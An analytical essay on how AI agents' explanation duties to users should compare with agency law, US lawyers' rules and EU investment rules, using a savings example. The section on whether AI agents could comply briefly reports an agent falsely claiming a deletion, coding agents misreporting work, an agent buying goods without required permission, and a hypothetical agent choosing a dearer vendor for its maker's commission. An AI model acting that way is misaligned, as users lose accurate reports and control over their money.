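# How Explanation Duties Should Change When AI Moves from Advising to Acting

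## Advice, delegation and the kinds of explanation

An explanation duty is an obligation to tell someone why a decision went as it did, or what another party has done on their behalf. Doctors owe such duties to patients, brokers to clients and public authorities to citizens, and what must be explained varies considerably between these relationships. Many AI systems now act as well as give answers. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which can book restaurants and buy tickets while its user does something else. This raises the question of whether people are owed a different explanation when software acts than when it advises, and how the duty should change as they delegate more.

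A *principal* is the person or organisation that an advisor or delegate works for. An *advisor* recommends, and the principal decides. A *delegate* decides and acts for the principal, within limits the principal has set. Advisors and delegates can be people or software. Lawyers use "agent" for anyone with authority to act for another, while computer scientists use it for software that takes actions in some environment, whether or not anyone has authorised those actions. "AI agent" has the second meaning.

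*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegating a task assigns authority and responsibility as well as work, which makes someone accountable for the outcome. It connects this to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a delegate may have its own aims and may withhold information that the principal would want. It says that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a system can still pursue a badly specified goal in ways its designers never meant. In either case, the principal gains the delegate's time and skill but no longer sees all of the work, and explanation is one way to recover some of the missing information.

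A saver with £20,000 in an account with a poor interest rate might ask an AI assistant to look after it. The assistant could (a) recommend a better account, (b) prepare the transfer and wait for the saver's approval, or (c) move the money whenever a better rate appears. The better account might pay half a percentage point more, worth £100 a year, but charge a penalty for early withdrawal, and the saver may soon need the money for a new roof. The same model could be behind all three versions, but people regard them differently. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for Mills (2026), reported in *The Mills Review*, respondents were asked about three similar arrangements: 36% said they would definitely or probably use AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations, 30% AI that acts but asks permission each time, and 20% AI that acts alone on goals set in advance.

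### Five roles for the user

Graded scales of automation predate the current technology. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank developed a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the user's remaining role. To illustrate the difference, they imagine giving the same agent, with the same model and tools, the same request at every level, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

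| Role of the user | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search queries, summarises reports on demand, completes code | Plans and runs the whole job |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, does its share of the tasks, reports progress and obstacles | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, asks which literature to explore further | Comments, pauses the work, requests changes |
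| 4. Approver | Shows its plan without inviting comment, picks the datasets, returns for passwords and sign-offs | Says beforehand which actions need approval, then approves or rejects them |
| 5. Observer | Produces the full report and works around obstacles alone | Reads the activity log, or switches the agent off |

The third label, "consultant", is ambiguous. In Feng's scale the *user* is the consultant, because the agent takes the initiative and consults the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for such systems, also lists a scale in which the AI is the consultant and a human calls on it. The UK review borrows Feng's roles for retail finance, but its summary describes the consultant as an AI that recommends while the human decides.

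On this definition, autonomy is separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs unattended all day. So a model's test scores can't determine the right explanation duty. The developer chooses the level of autonomy, and Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies could certify the maximum.

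The scale also has no single point where advice ends and delegation begins. Feng's level 4 agent decides by itself which datasets to download, then asks the user to confirm the format of the report. It is a delegate for the first decision and close to an advisor for the second, so it is safer to classify decisions than whole systems. In version (b) of the savings example, the saver decides whether the transfer goes ahead, but the assistant has already decided which accounts the saver will never hear about. Version (c) is closest to the observer level, although a saver who can change the limits next month has more control than Feng's observer, who has only an off-switch.

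### Five forms of disclosure

"Explanation" is a loose word for several things that reach people at different times and are useful for different purposes.

The earliest disclosure is the *mandate*, the goals, permissions and limits that the principal gives the delegate before it acts. Although the principal issues it, it belongs among the disclosures because the saver can set sensible limits only after learning what the assistant will be able to do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives a simple example: Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times, after which the permission lapses. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want more settled in advance, including what oversight applies and how control returns to people. They object that current practice buries such decisions in prompts and software settings. Mateescu holds that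 accepting a platform's general terms is not enough to authorise anything, and that users must be able to withdraw authority they have given.

A mandate lets the principal decide whether to delegate and how much, and it also matters after something has gone wrong. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes losses caused by behaviour within the granted authority from violations of that authority. If the saver had ruled out accounts with withdrawal penalties, a transfer into one would be a violation. Without that instruction, the transfer would be a poor choice at worst, and the argument about who should bear the loss would be quite different.

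*Prior reasons* are given before a particular decision so that the principal can judge it. In versions (a) and (b), the assistant would set out the extra half point and the withdrawal penalty, and the saver, who knows about the roof, could say no. Prior reasons serve this purpose only if the reader still has something to decide. Feng's example shows how the same text can lose that function. The level 3 agent submits its research plan for comment and rewrites it, while the level 4 agent displays a plan and carries on. A user may read both plans with equal care but is asked to judge only the first.

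While the work is under way, the principal may receive *notice* that something important has happened or changed. Notice lets the principal intervene if it arrives in time and there is a way to stop the work. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring, and they ask for stricter safeguards where an action is hard to undo, such as a financial trade or a sent email. Notice that the assistant is locking up the £20,000 is much more useful the day before it happens than the day after. But an assistant that reports every small movement in rates leaves the saver with the work they wanted to hand over.

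An *account* is a report after the event of what the delegate did and what resulted. The principal can use it to correct things, by reversing a transfer, tightening the mandate or dismissing the delegate, and to seek redress for a loss. Mateescu's useful standard is that users should be able to identify which actions the system took, under which authority and by what operational logic, without having to understand its technical architecture. An account can therefore include reasons. They come too late to inform the decision, but they help the saver judge whether to keep the arrangement.

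The *record* is the log of actions, inputs and permissions, kept so that others can later audit what happened. It usually goes unread, and it matters most when someone doubts the account, which the delegate may have written itself. Mills lists what a consumer needs to contest an AI-driven decision: a way to recognise that something has gone wrong, records at the firm that show what happened, enough understanding of the decision logic to explain the outcome, and a clear route to complain. A log alone meets only one of these needs, and a saver who never learns that the money moved will not ask to see it.

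### Three audiences

In the savings example the principal also bears the result, but often someone else does. When a bank screens loan applications with AI, the bank is the principal and the applicant is an *affected person*, someone the decision concerns but the system does not work for. The same can hold in medicine. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on autonomous diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, treats a system's technical opacity and the failure to communicate with patients as separate deficits. A hospital could make the system transparent to its doctors without improving communication with patients.

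Beyond both stands the *outside checker*: a regulator, an auditor, an ombudsman or a court.

These audiences need different kinds of explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) separate three purposes. *Justification* concerns whether the model should be used at all, given the whole population it will be used on. Experts test and audit the model to settle this, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. *Recourse* means telling an affected person what to change to get a better decision next time. *Contestability* means having enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision already made.

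Huang and Grote's loan case shows that an explanation can offer good recourse without exposing an error. A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would change if some input were different. For instance, the bank would have approved the loan had the applicant's income been $5,000 higher. This gives the applicant a target, but if the bank had the wrong income on file, the applicant still wouldn't know that the refusal rested on a mistake. Huang and Grote judge counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding such errors.

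Outside checkers tend to want information about patterns across decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that leading AI companies disclose to policymakers how autonomously AI agents carry out the companies' research, which decisions the companies refuse to delegate, how they keep human approvers from rubber-stamping, and any instance in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. None of these disclosures gives the reasoning behind a single decision. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a review of European legal requirements, similarly distinguishes local explanations of one result from global explanations of the whole system. Overseeing individual outputs requires local explanations, keeping a provider's testing disciplined requires global ones, and challenging a decision requires both.

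### Four candidate answers

The literature on AI and delegation suggests four answers to how the savings assistant's duty should change between (a) and (c), and they can only partly be combined.

The simplest view is that the duty grows with autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng's levels and holds that higher ones demand more rigorous governance controls. Applied to disclosure, the reasoning is that nobody catches a mistake at a step taken without a person, so something has to replace the lost check. Version (c) would owe the saver everything (a) owes and more. It is hard to say what else it should owe, since a long explanation of a transfer that nobody will review does not restore the check.

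Others hold that the duty changes in kind. Mills finds that as the human moves from deciding to observing, questions of accuracy and reliance give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* calls the accountability implications of autonomous systems "qualitatively different" from those of decision support, because whoever makes the decision is usually held accountable for it. On this view, version (c) could require fewer prior reasons than (a) but a much fuller mandate and account. The view is weakest in the middle of the scale, where one system advises and acts within the same hour.

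On a third view, the duty to explain depends on the AI's real influence over the decision, whatever its formal role. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still give final approval. There is experimental support for this concern. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of Wharton ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of them, 359 participants followed the AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. They were always free to overrule it. If savers behave the same way, (a) may require nearly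 as much explanation as (c). But influence varies between savers and is hard for a provider to observe, while it is easy to see who carried out the action.

The last answer would replace reasons with proof of performance. As Huang and Grote set out the argument, though they are mainly interested in contesting decisions, if a model does well on a large enough test set and real cases resemble the test cases, its measured error rate is a reliable guide to its future one, and no one needs to look inside the model to establish that. Tomašev and colleagues lend this some support, since they doubt that explainability is reliable or scalable enough to be the basis of trust. The saver would then see what earlier customers had earned after fees, but no reasons for any particular move. Much depends on whether real cases resemble the test cases, because models that excel in testing do fail when circumstances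 change. And this saver could not learn from good average results whether it was a mistake to lock up the money for the roof.

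## What an agent must tell the person it acts for

A person who looked after the £20,000 for the saver would already owe the saver information under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as brokers, lawyers and employees. The law calls these people agents, and from here on "agent" on its own has that meaning. In the United States, judges made most of this law, and it varies by state. Courts often consult a summary of it, the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) reproduces many of the summary's sections.

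Under §1.01, agency arises when a principal shows assent to an agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests first. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) also treats as essential the agent's power to change the principal's legal position towards outsiders. Someone who can sign a saver up for a savings account has this power, which merely recommending the account would not give them. The duties below therefore begin roughly at the point where someone can act for the saver, although an advisor may owe similar duties under other rules.

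DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter, describes the agent as an extension of the principal. The principal can send new instructions at any time, and the agent must follow them as the principal would now wish. Agents have to keep their principals informed mainly because principals can't give sensible instructions otherwise. A saver, for example, can't give sensible instructions about money without knowing where it is. A trustee is more of a substitute than an extension, and owes explanations on different terms.

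The outcome of a suit over nondisclosure can depend on whether the defendant was legally an agent. DeMott recounts a suit against the travel site Priceline, which invited customers to name their price for a hotel room. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference on top of its stated fee without telling the customer. The customers argued that Priceline was their agent and had wronged them by not disclosing this. They lost because the courts did not accept that Priceline was their agent.

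### The duty to provide facts

What an agent must report depends partly on what the principal has authorised. Section 2.02 gives the agent authority to do what the principal has asked for or implied, and acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Section 8.09 obliges the agent to stay within that authority and follow lawful instructions. Section 8.08 requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. The agent can reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 post if the post has been unreliable lately. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

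The main duty to inform is in §8.11, which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses to examine AI agents. The duty has six elements, described here as they apply to a human agent who manages the saver's money.

| Element of §8.11 | Applied to the £20,000 |
|---|---|
| Reasonable effort | The agent must try to get the information to the saver, but does not guarantee that the saver reads it |
| Facts | The interest rate, the withdrawal penalty, the date of the transfer |
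| The agent knows them, has reason to know them or should know them | A penalty counts even if the agent never read the terms that contain it |
| The agent has reason to think the principal would want them, or they are material to the agent's duties | An agent who has heard about the roof must mention the penalty |
| Subject to what the principal has indicated | The saver can ask for less than the usual information, or for more |
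| No breach of a superior duty to someone else | The agent need not reveal another client's secrets |

The agent does not usually have to say why one account looked better than another. An agent who reports the extra half point, the penalty and the date has done what §8.11 requires, even if the saver can't tell how the agent weighed them. But some reasons are also important facts, such as a commission that led the agent to prefer one bank. Agents must also disclose their own breaches of duty, and Kolt notes that the agent must show that the disclosure was sufficient. The agent must therefore disclose any motive that amounts to a conflict of interest.

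Savers who want reasons can still get them by asking. An agent must follow lawful instructions about the work, and "tell me why before you move anything" is presumably one. Agency law therefore lets the principal require reasons, though it doesn't require them by default.

Section 8.12 requires the agent to keep and provide accounts of the money and property it handles. This is a narrower sense of "account" than the one used earlier, since a list of transfers with dates and amounts would satisfy the requirement.

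The principal can narrow the agent's duty to inform under §8.11, so a saver can opt out of routine news by saying so. Conflicts of interest are harder to waive. Under §8.06, the principal's consent is valid only if the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts, except those the principal already knows or does not wish to know. The consent must also concern a specific act or a type of act that could reasonably be expected.

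### An appraisal the seller did not want

A family dispute in Vermont tested that exception. In 2006 a 93-year-old man left his house in Brooklyn to live with his niece, who had once held a real estate licence and agreed to help him sell it. A neighbouring church had the house appraised at $615,000 and offered $570,000, which he refused. The niece thought the offer was low and promised to look into the house's market value. Her brother had recommended a specialist commercial appraisal, but she never got one. In 2007 she bought the house herself for $600,000. She paid half in cash, for her brother and sister, and her uncle treated the rest as an advance on her inheritance and a credit towards the cost of his care. After he died, his estate sued her.

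The trial judge held that the niece had been her uncle's agent, knew that the price was too low and had withheld material information by failing to obtain a second appraisal. Vermont's highest court reversed the award. It found no breach even if she was his agent, so it did not decide whether she was. The uncle was fully competent and believed the house to be worth between $600,000 and $800,000. His own lawyer met him twice in private and asked whether he wanted an appraisal, and he said no, explaining that his niece's care would even things out. The niece also had no valuation to withhold from him.

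The estate had complained of self-dealing, so the court applied the rule on consent in §8.06 rather than §8.11. Both sections cover what an agent should know as well as what the agent does know, but neither requires the agent to disclose information the principal does not want. The court said that an agent need not look for material facts the principal has declined, but must make sure the principal understands what he is giving up or, if the agent can't, find him independent advice. The court contrasted an Illinois case in which a broker breached his duty by buying land from a client without disclosing development costs and profits he already knew.

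The uncle gave up one particular document, after a lawyer had asked him about it in private. A user who ticks "don't bother me with details" while installing an app has done nothing comparable. The decision is weaker authority for waivers between strangers because the court relied on earlier cases about dealings within families.

### Lawyers and the decisions that clients keep

American lawyers are agents with a fuller duty to explain. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states have adopted with variations, divide decisions between lawyer and client. Under Rule 1.2, the client sets the objectives and decides whether to settle. In a criminal case, the client also decides how to plead, whether to waive a jury and whether to testify. The lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue those objectives, but has implied authority to take the steps the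 work requires.

Rule 1.4 connects explanation to this division. Lawyers must keep clients reasonably informed and answer their reasonable requests for information. They must also explain matters as far as is reasonably necessary for the client to make informed decisions about the representation. Merely reporting an $80,000 settlement offer would not be enough, because the client has to decide whether to accept it and needs to know how the case might go at trial. The lawyer's choice of which witness to question first needs much less explanation. Under the official comments to the rule, lawyers don't ordinarily have to describe trial or negotiation strategy in detail, and a lawyer who must act at once during a trial can inform the client afterwards.

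Under the comments, a client can also give permission in advance. If the client has already said that any offer above $75,000 is acceptable, the lawyer can accept the $80,000 offer without consulting the client again. The lawyer can rely on that permission until circumstances change materially or the client withdraws it.

These rules come closer than the Restatement to a scheme for graded autonomy. The lawyer explains a decision beforehand when the client still has to make it. Once the client has handed it over, the lawyer mainly owes notice of material changes and a report of what happened. For the savings assistant, the rules would require it to explain the withdrawal penalty before each approval in version (b). In version (c), the explanation would come earlier, when the saver decides whether the assistant may use accounts with penalties at all. The saver in (c) needs no less explanation,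 but needs it once, in a more general form, and when they may not yet know which details will matter.

### Whether an AI agent could comply

Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, which customers to approach and how often to report back. Before delegating, the user can't easily tell whether a general-purpose assistant is any good at running a shop. Afterwards, the user may see the profit but not know whether the agent made it honestly. Kolt expects both problems to get worse as goals become more complex and harder to measure.

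Kolt uses agency law to think about such problems and does not claim that it already applies to software. Section 8.11 is awkward to apply to AI agents because it depends on what the agent knows or should know. Researchers have not settled what an AI agent "knows", or whether it communicates this accurately.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, go further and argue that AI agents cannot reliably meet the duty of disclosure. They identify four things that it presupposes:

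1. *The agent knows what it knows.* Language models often express high confidence in answers that turn out to be wrong.
2. *The agent can report how it reached a conclusion.* A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, as experiments on stated reasons have found.
3. *The agent has a stable picture of its own state.* One AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session.
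4. *The agent can forecast what its actions will cost.* On the same coding task, the same model's consumption of tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge, varied by up to thirty times between runs. Models also underestimated their own consumption.

Cheong and colleagues are persuasive about the models' limitations, but not all of those limitations matter under §8.11. The section requires an agent to provide facts, so an agent does not breach it merely by being unable to reconstruct how they reached a decision. Many human agents would struggle to say exactly why they preferred one supplier to another. The evidence about written reasoning is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to hold AI agents to something like the lawyers' Rule 1.4.

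The objection about cost is also weaker than it looks, because an agent has to provide only what it knows or should know. A provider can measure a thirtyfold spread in cost and tell customers about it. A spending cap would protect customers better than a forecast.

The false report of a deletion is more serious, and coding agents have misreported their work too. An agent that says something is done when it isn't has failed in its duty, however that duty is interpreted. In this case, the system held the correct information, and the mistake was relying on the model to report it. Ordinary software can check whether a file still contains a name or whether a payment has cleared. A company could therefore base its reports to the saver on the bank's confirmations instead of the model's account.

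Such checks can't establish what is worth reporting. The bank's confirmation would show that £20,000 had gone into an account with a withdrawal penalty, but something would still have to connect this with the roof and warn the saver in time. A model whose confidence is unreliable may miss the connection without any sign of doubt. It is also unclear how often this could happen before the model counted as careless. In discussing the duty of care, Cheong and colleagues point out that standards for brokers and surgeons come from licensing, malpractice cases and professional codes, whereas AI benchmarks only rank models. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* partly answers this with a contract between user, provider and AI agent that lists duties, including disclosure, in terms that testers can measure. The contract would at least set a standard for each service, though the provider would probably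 write it.

### Discipline through design

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply to such worries that nobody should expect software to respond to duties and penalties as people do. They propose treating agency law as a specification that lists harms to avoid, and asking how engineers can meet it. An AI agent mostly acts through other companies' services, which can require a verified account and an authenticated payment, limit the number of requests and reject unwanted ones. Desai and Riedl consider these controls "arguably stronger" than the discipline the law imposes on a human agent.

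They are probably right about the duty to stay within authority. If a payment service refuses anything over $100, the principal never has to sue for the missing $50. But the controls work only where someone has put them in place. OpenAI's Operator, an early AI agent that used a web browser, was supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. A *Washington Post* reporter said it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without consulting him, and his credit card company notified him of the purchase.

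Limits on what an agent may do also do little to fulfil its duty to inform the user. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user asks for a phonograph costing less than $450. The AI agent buys one for $350 although another vendor sells the identical model for $300, perhaps because the agent's maker earns a commission from the more expensive vendor. No payment limit would catch this, and the user may be quite happy with the purchase. Desai and Riedl recognise this gap and want developers to train models for loyalty as well as the current main aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They would also add disclosure, by which they mean making clear that an AI agent is acting for someone, but this mainly helps the businesses it deals with.

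The proposed remedy for the user is for the agent to explain its actions both before and after it takes them. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to get a document to an office by nine the next morning and says it's urgent. The agent spends $150 on a courier. Afterwards, the agent could explain that it chose this service because the request was urgent and set no price limit, which would help the user judge whether it had exceeded its authority. If the agent gave the same explanation before the purchase, the user could add a limit.

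This is more than §8.11 requires of a human agent. Desai and Riedl warn that an AI agent's stated rationale may not match how it worked, and they doubt that liability should depend on it. This is less of a problem for the explanation beforehand, because the user can see that the AI agent is about to spend $150 and has assumed that price doesn't matter, and can correct both points whatever process produced them. The explanation afterwards is less secure, because the user has to rely on it as evidence of why something happened. A log of the options and prices that the AI agent retrieved would be better evidence.

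### Who would owe the duty

None of this means that the AI agent itself has a duty. Kolt quotes a comment to §1.04 of the Restatement that treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, at least "at present". Adrian McCullagh reaches the same conclusion for the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). AI systems have no legal personality, so they can't give legal assent or take on fiduciary obligations. Section 1.01 of the Restatement requires the agent to consent, which software can't do however well it performs.

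Kolt mentions the suggestion that the case for applying agency law to AI grows stronger as systems become more autonomous. He also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful as that happens, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. Chesterman's view is more convincing on disclosure. If only the AI agent owed the duty to disclose, a saver who had not heard about the penalty would have a claim only against software with no money. Companies would also have an incentive to blame their software to avoid liability. Air Canada has already argued that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an argument that Desai and Riedl think nobody should encourage.

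So the duty has to rest on a company or a person, and the two fullest proposals differ on what it includes. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks would place duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on the deployer, the organisation that puts the system in front of users. These duties would arise when a system's marketing, design and behaviour lead users to trust it as they would a professional. Marks does not list a duty of disclosure, but loyalty would probably require some. Marks takes loyalty to rule out kickbacks, and under §8.06 a principal can accept a conflict of interest only after hearing the material facts. The saver's withdrawal penalty involves no such conflict, so a saver who was not warned about it would have to argue that a careful deployer would have given a warning.

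*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) proposes four duties for developers: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Candour means disclosing the material facts users need to protect their interests, at the start and whenever something material changes, such as the model, its memory or the point at which it intervenes. Lange wants developers to announce such changes in advance, give reasons that make sense to users and allow time to adjust.

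Candour in this sense concerns the product more than its individual decisions. If an update made the savings assistant care less about easy access to money, Lange would require the developer to tell the saver about the update, but not necessarily about Tuesday's transfer, which Section 8.11 would cover. A sensible division would have the developer, who knows how the model has changed, report those changes, and the deployer, who can see the saver's account, report what happens to the money. This division also fits Lange's principle that duties fall on whoever exercises the relevant control.

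Lange's account also challenges the idea that disclosure should grow with autonomy. In his view, fiduciary duties arise because a developer designs a system that invites people to rely on it, and these duties become more demanding as users confide more in the system and use it for longer. He expects more candour from an AI companion than from a productivity assistant. Yet the companion may never act on its user's behalf, while the assistant may send emails and spend money. If Lange is right, an advisor can owe as much disclosure as a delegate, or more, though the duty would not come from agency law.

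Either proposal could have little effect if companies could contract out of it. The parties can change agency duties to some extent by agreement, and *AI agent agency* reports that providers often use their terms of service to cap liability and send disputes to arbitration. Marks would not let deployers disclaim fiduciary duties through boilerplate terms. The Vermont decision suggests a less absolute rule, under which users could give up particular information if they understood what they were giving up. A saver could then tell the assistant not to report small changes in rates, but a clause deep in the terms of service would not excuse the company from mentioning the penalty.

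## Investment advisers and portfolio managers

European investment law covers advising and acting in the same few articles, so the two roles are easier to compare than in agency law. MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, applies to both investment advisers, who recommend investments, and portfolio managers, who buy and sell for clients without asking first. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/565, made under the directive, sets out the detailed rules. The UK kept both, with some amendments, when it left the EU.

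These rules do not cover ordinary savings accounts. But if the saver with £20,000 invests in funds instead, they could go to an adviser who suggests a fund or to a manager who picks one.

### One test of suitability

Under Article 25 of the directive, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness and reporting to clients*, advisers and portfolio managers must both find out how much the client knows about investing, what losses the client could bear and what the client hopes to achieve. Under Article 54 of the regulation, *Assessment of suitability and suitability reports*, the firm must use this information to assess each transaction it recommends or carries out. If nothing on offer suits the client, the adviser may not recommend anything and the manager may not trade.

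The test is quite demanding when a firm moves a client from one investment to another. Suppose the saver holds a fund that charges 0.8% a year, and a similar fund charges 0.4%. On £20,000, switching saves £80 a year. If the switch costs £200 in dealing charges, it takes two and a half years to pay for itself, so a client who needs the money for a roof next spring would lose by switching. An adviser must do this analysis before recommending the switch, and a manager must do it before making one. Both must be able to show that the benefits outweigh the costs, so a portfolio manager needs reasons for a switch even if the client never sees them.

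The firm remains fully responsible for assessing suitability even when an automated system makes the recommendation or the decision to trade. For AI agents, the best reading of agency law also puts the duty on a company, not on the software. European investment law already did so for both automated advice and automated management.

### Reasons before a trade or a report afterwards

The duties of advisers and portfolio managers differ once the firm has made its assessment. Before the transaction, an adviser must give a retail client (an ordinary customer rather than a professional investor) a written statement that sets out the advice and explains how it meets the client's preferences and objectives. Article 54 also requires the adviser to relate the advice to the length of the investment and the client's knowledge, experience and attitude to risk. If the statement says a fund is suitable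 because the client can leave the money alone for five years, a client who needs it sooner has a good chance of noticing the mistake.

A portfolio manager does not have to give clients such a statement before a trade. Instead, the firm and the client sign an agreement at the start that lists the types of investment and transaction the manager may use, and any that are prohibited. The client then receives periodic reports, normally every three months. Clients can also ask for a confirmation of each trade as it happens, which includes facts such as the price and the date but not the manager's reasons.

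| | Adviser to a retail client | Portfolio manager for a retail client |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Written agreement only if the firm will reassess suitability periodically | Written agreement listing permitted and prohibited investments |
| Suitability | Assesses each recommendation | Assesses each trade |
| Before a trade | Written statement of the advice and why it suits the client | No statement |
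| After a large fall in value | Generally no notice | Notice at every 10% (EU only) |
| In periodic reports | The service and its costs | The same, plus an updated statement of how the investments suit the client |

The last row of the table shows that portfolio managers also have to explain themselves, but they explain the portfolio as it stands, after the trades. A report that describes the portfolio as suitable for a five-year investor would alert the saver to the problem with the roof just as well as an adviser's statement would, but up to three months later. If the saver can sell the fund cheaply, the delay costs little. If the fund has an exit charge or its price has dropped, the delay could cost a lot. This suggests that the timing of an explanation should depend partly on how easily the decision can be reversed, whoever makes it. The rules on portfolio managers mostly don't distinguish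 trades in this way.

Even an adviser can sometimes explain late. If the client agrees to a deal by telephone, for instance, and the firm can't deliver the written statement in time, Article 25 allows it to send the statement immediately afterwards, provided the client consented to this and had the option of delaying the transaction. An AI adviser would struggle to use this exception because an app can display a written statement in seconds.

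European law goes further than disclosure for one kind of conflict of interest. The European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026) explains that MiFID II prohibits portfolio managers from keeping commissions from the companies whose products they choose. The ban also covers advisers who call themselves independent, but other advisers may still accept commissions under certain conditions. There is some logic to being stricter with portfolio managers than with these other advisers. A client who hears that an adviser earns a commission can treat the recommendation with suspicion or get a second opinion. A portfolio manager's client can't do this for each trade, and a disclosure in the next quarterly report would come after the manager had bought the product.

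MiFID II also covers firms that only carry out their clients' orders. If the investment is simple and the client has asked for the transaction, such a firm need not assess whether it is appropriate, but must tell the client that it hasn't done so. Although the firm acts for the client, it owes much less explanation than an adviser who never handles the client's money. The duty to explain depends on how far the client relies on the firm's judgement. A version of the savings assistant that chose a fund and waited for approval would probably count as an adviser under these rules, even though it also placed the order.

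### A notice at every 10%

Article 62 of the Delegated Regulation adds a duty to report large losses during the reporting period. Transact, a British investment platform, quotes the rule in its guidance for managers. If the portfolio falls by 10% from its value at the start of the period, the manager must tell the client by the end of that business day, and again at each further multiple of 10%. A client who begins the quarter with £100,000 therefore receives a notice when the portfolio reaches £90,000 and another at £80,000. If the portfolio crosses a threshold on a non-business day, the manager has until the end of the next business day.

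Deposits and withdrawals complicate the calculation, since they change the portfolio's value without being gains or losses. Transact adds withdrawals back to the current value and adds deposits to the opening value:

Change = [(current value + withdrawals) − (opening value + deposits)] ÷ (opening value + deposits)

Suppose the client with £100,000 pays in another £10,000, and the portfolio is later worth £98,000. It has lost £12,000 of £110,000, or 10.9%, so the client should receive a notice even though the portfolio is only £2,000 below its original value. If the client had instead taken out £15,000 and the portfolio was later worth £84,000, the loss would be about 1%, too small to require a notice.

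The count also restarts each reporting period. A portfolio that falls from £100,000 to £91,000 by the end of one quarter triggers no notice. In the next quarter, the first threshold is £81,900, so the client could lose 18% over the two quarters without receiving a notice. Another client whose portfolio dips from £100,000 to £89,000 for a day and then recovers would receive one.

The rule also requires someone to see the whole portfolio. Transact sends its alerts to managers and advisers and leaves them to contact the client, because the manager may also be looking after assets elsewhere that have risen in value. An AI assistant that could see only one of the saver's accounts might well raise a false alarm for the same reason.

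### Why the UK dropped the notice

Before abolishing the rule, the UK relaxed it through temporary measures that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British investment firms, introduced in March 2020 during the market turmoil of the early pandemic. By late 2022, according to the FCA's *10% depreciation notifications*, a firm could send a retail client just one notice per reporting period if it warned the client that it might not send more, reminded them how to check their portfolio and contact the firm, and directed them to general information about market conditions. The FCA wanted this information to help clients make considered decisions rather than act on impulse.

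The main worry about the notices' effect on clients was that they would prompt impulsive selling. A client who sells in alarm after a portfolio falls from £100,000 to £90,000 misses any later recovery and is left with a permanent loss of £10,000. Financial Planning Today's *FCA confirms permanent axe for 10% portfolio drop rule* reports that advisers consistently criticised the notices for unsettling investors and creating unnecessary administration.

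The published evidence is mostly opinion. In HM Treasury's *Wholesale Markets Review Consultation Response*, most respondents said the 10% drop notices did not generally improve investor protection, especially for clients who had given a manager discretion. A majority wanted to abolish them, though some saw value in reports on transactions that can leave a client owing more money. According to a memorandum quoted in King's *Government looks to abolish 10% drop notification*, professional clients had also told the government that repeated notices weren't useful. They preferred to agree their own reporting arrangements with firms. This is weak evidence about ordinary savers, who are less likely to follow their portfolios closely or to be able to negotiate how firms report to them.

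The Treasury deleted Article 62 from UK law through *The Markets in Financial Instruments (Investor Reporting) (Amendment) Regulations 2022*. The deletion took effect on 18 January 2023, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Government removes MiFID II's 10% depreciation reporting rule*. The Treasury did not produce a full impact assessment because it foresaw no significant impact on the private, voluntary or public sector.

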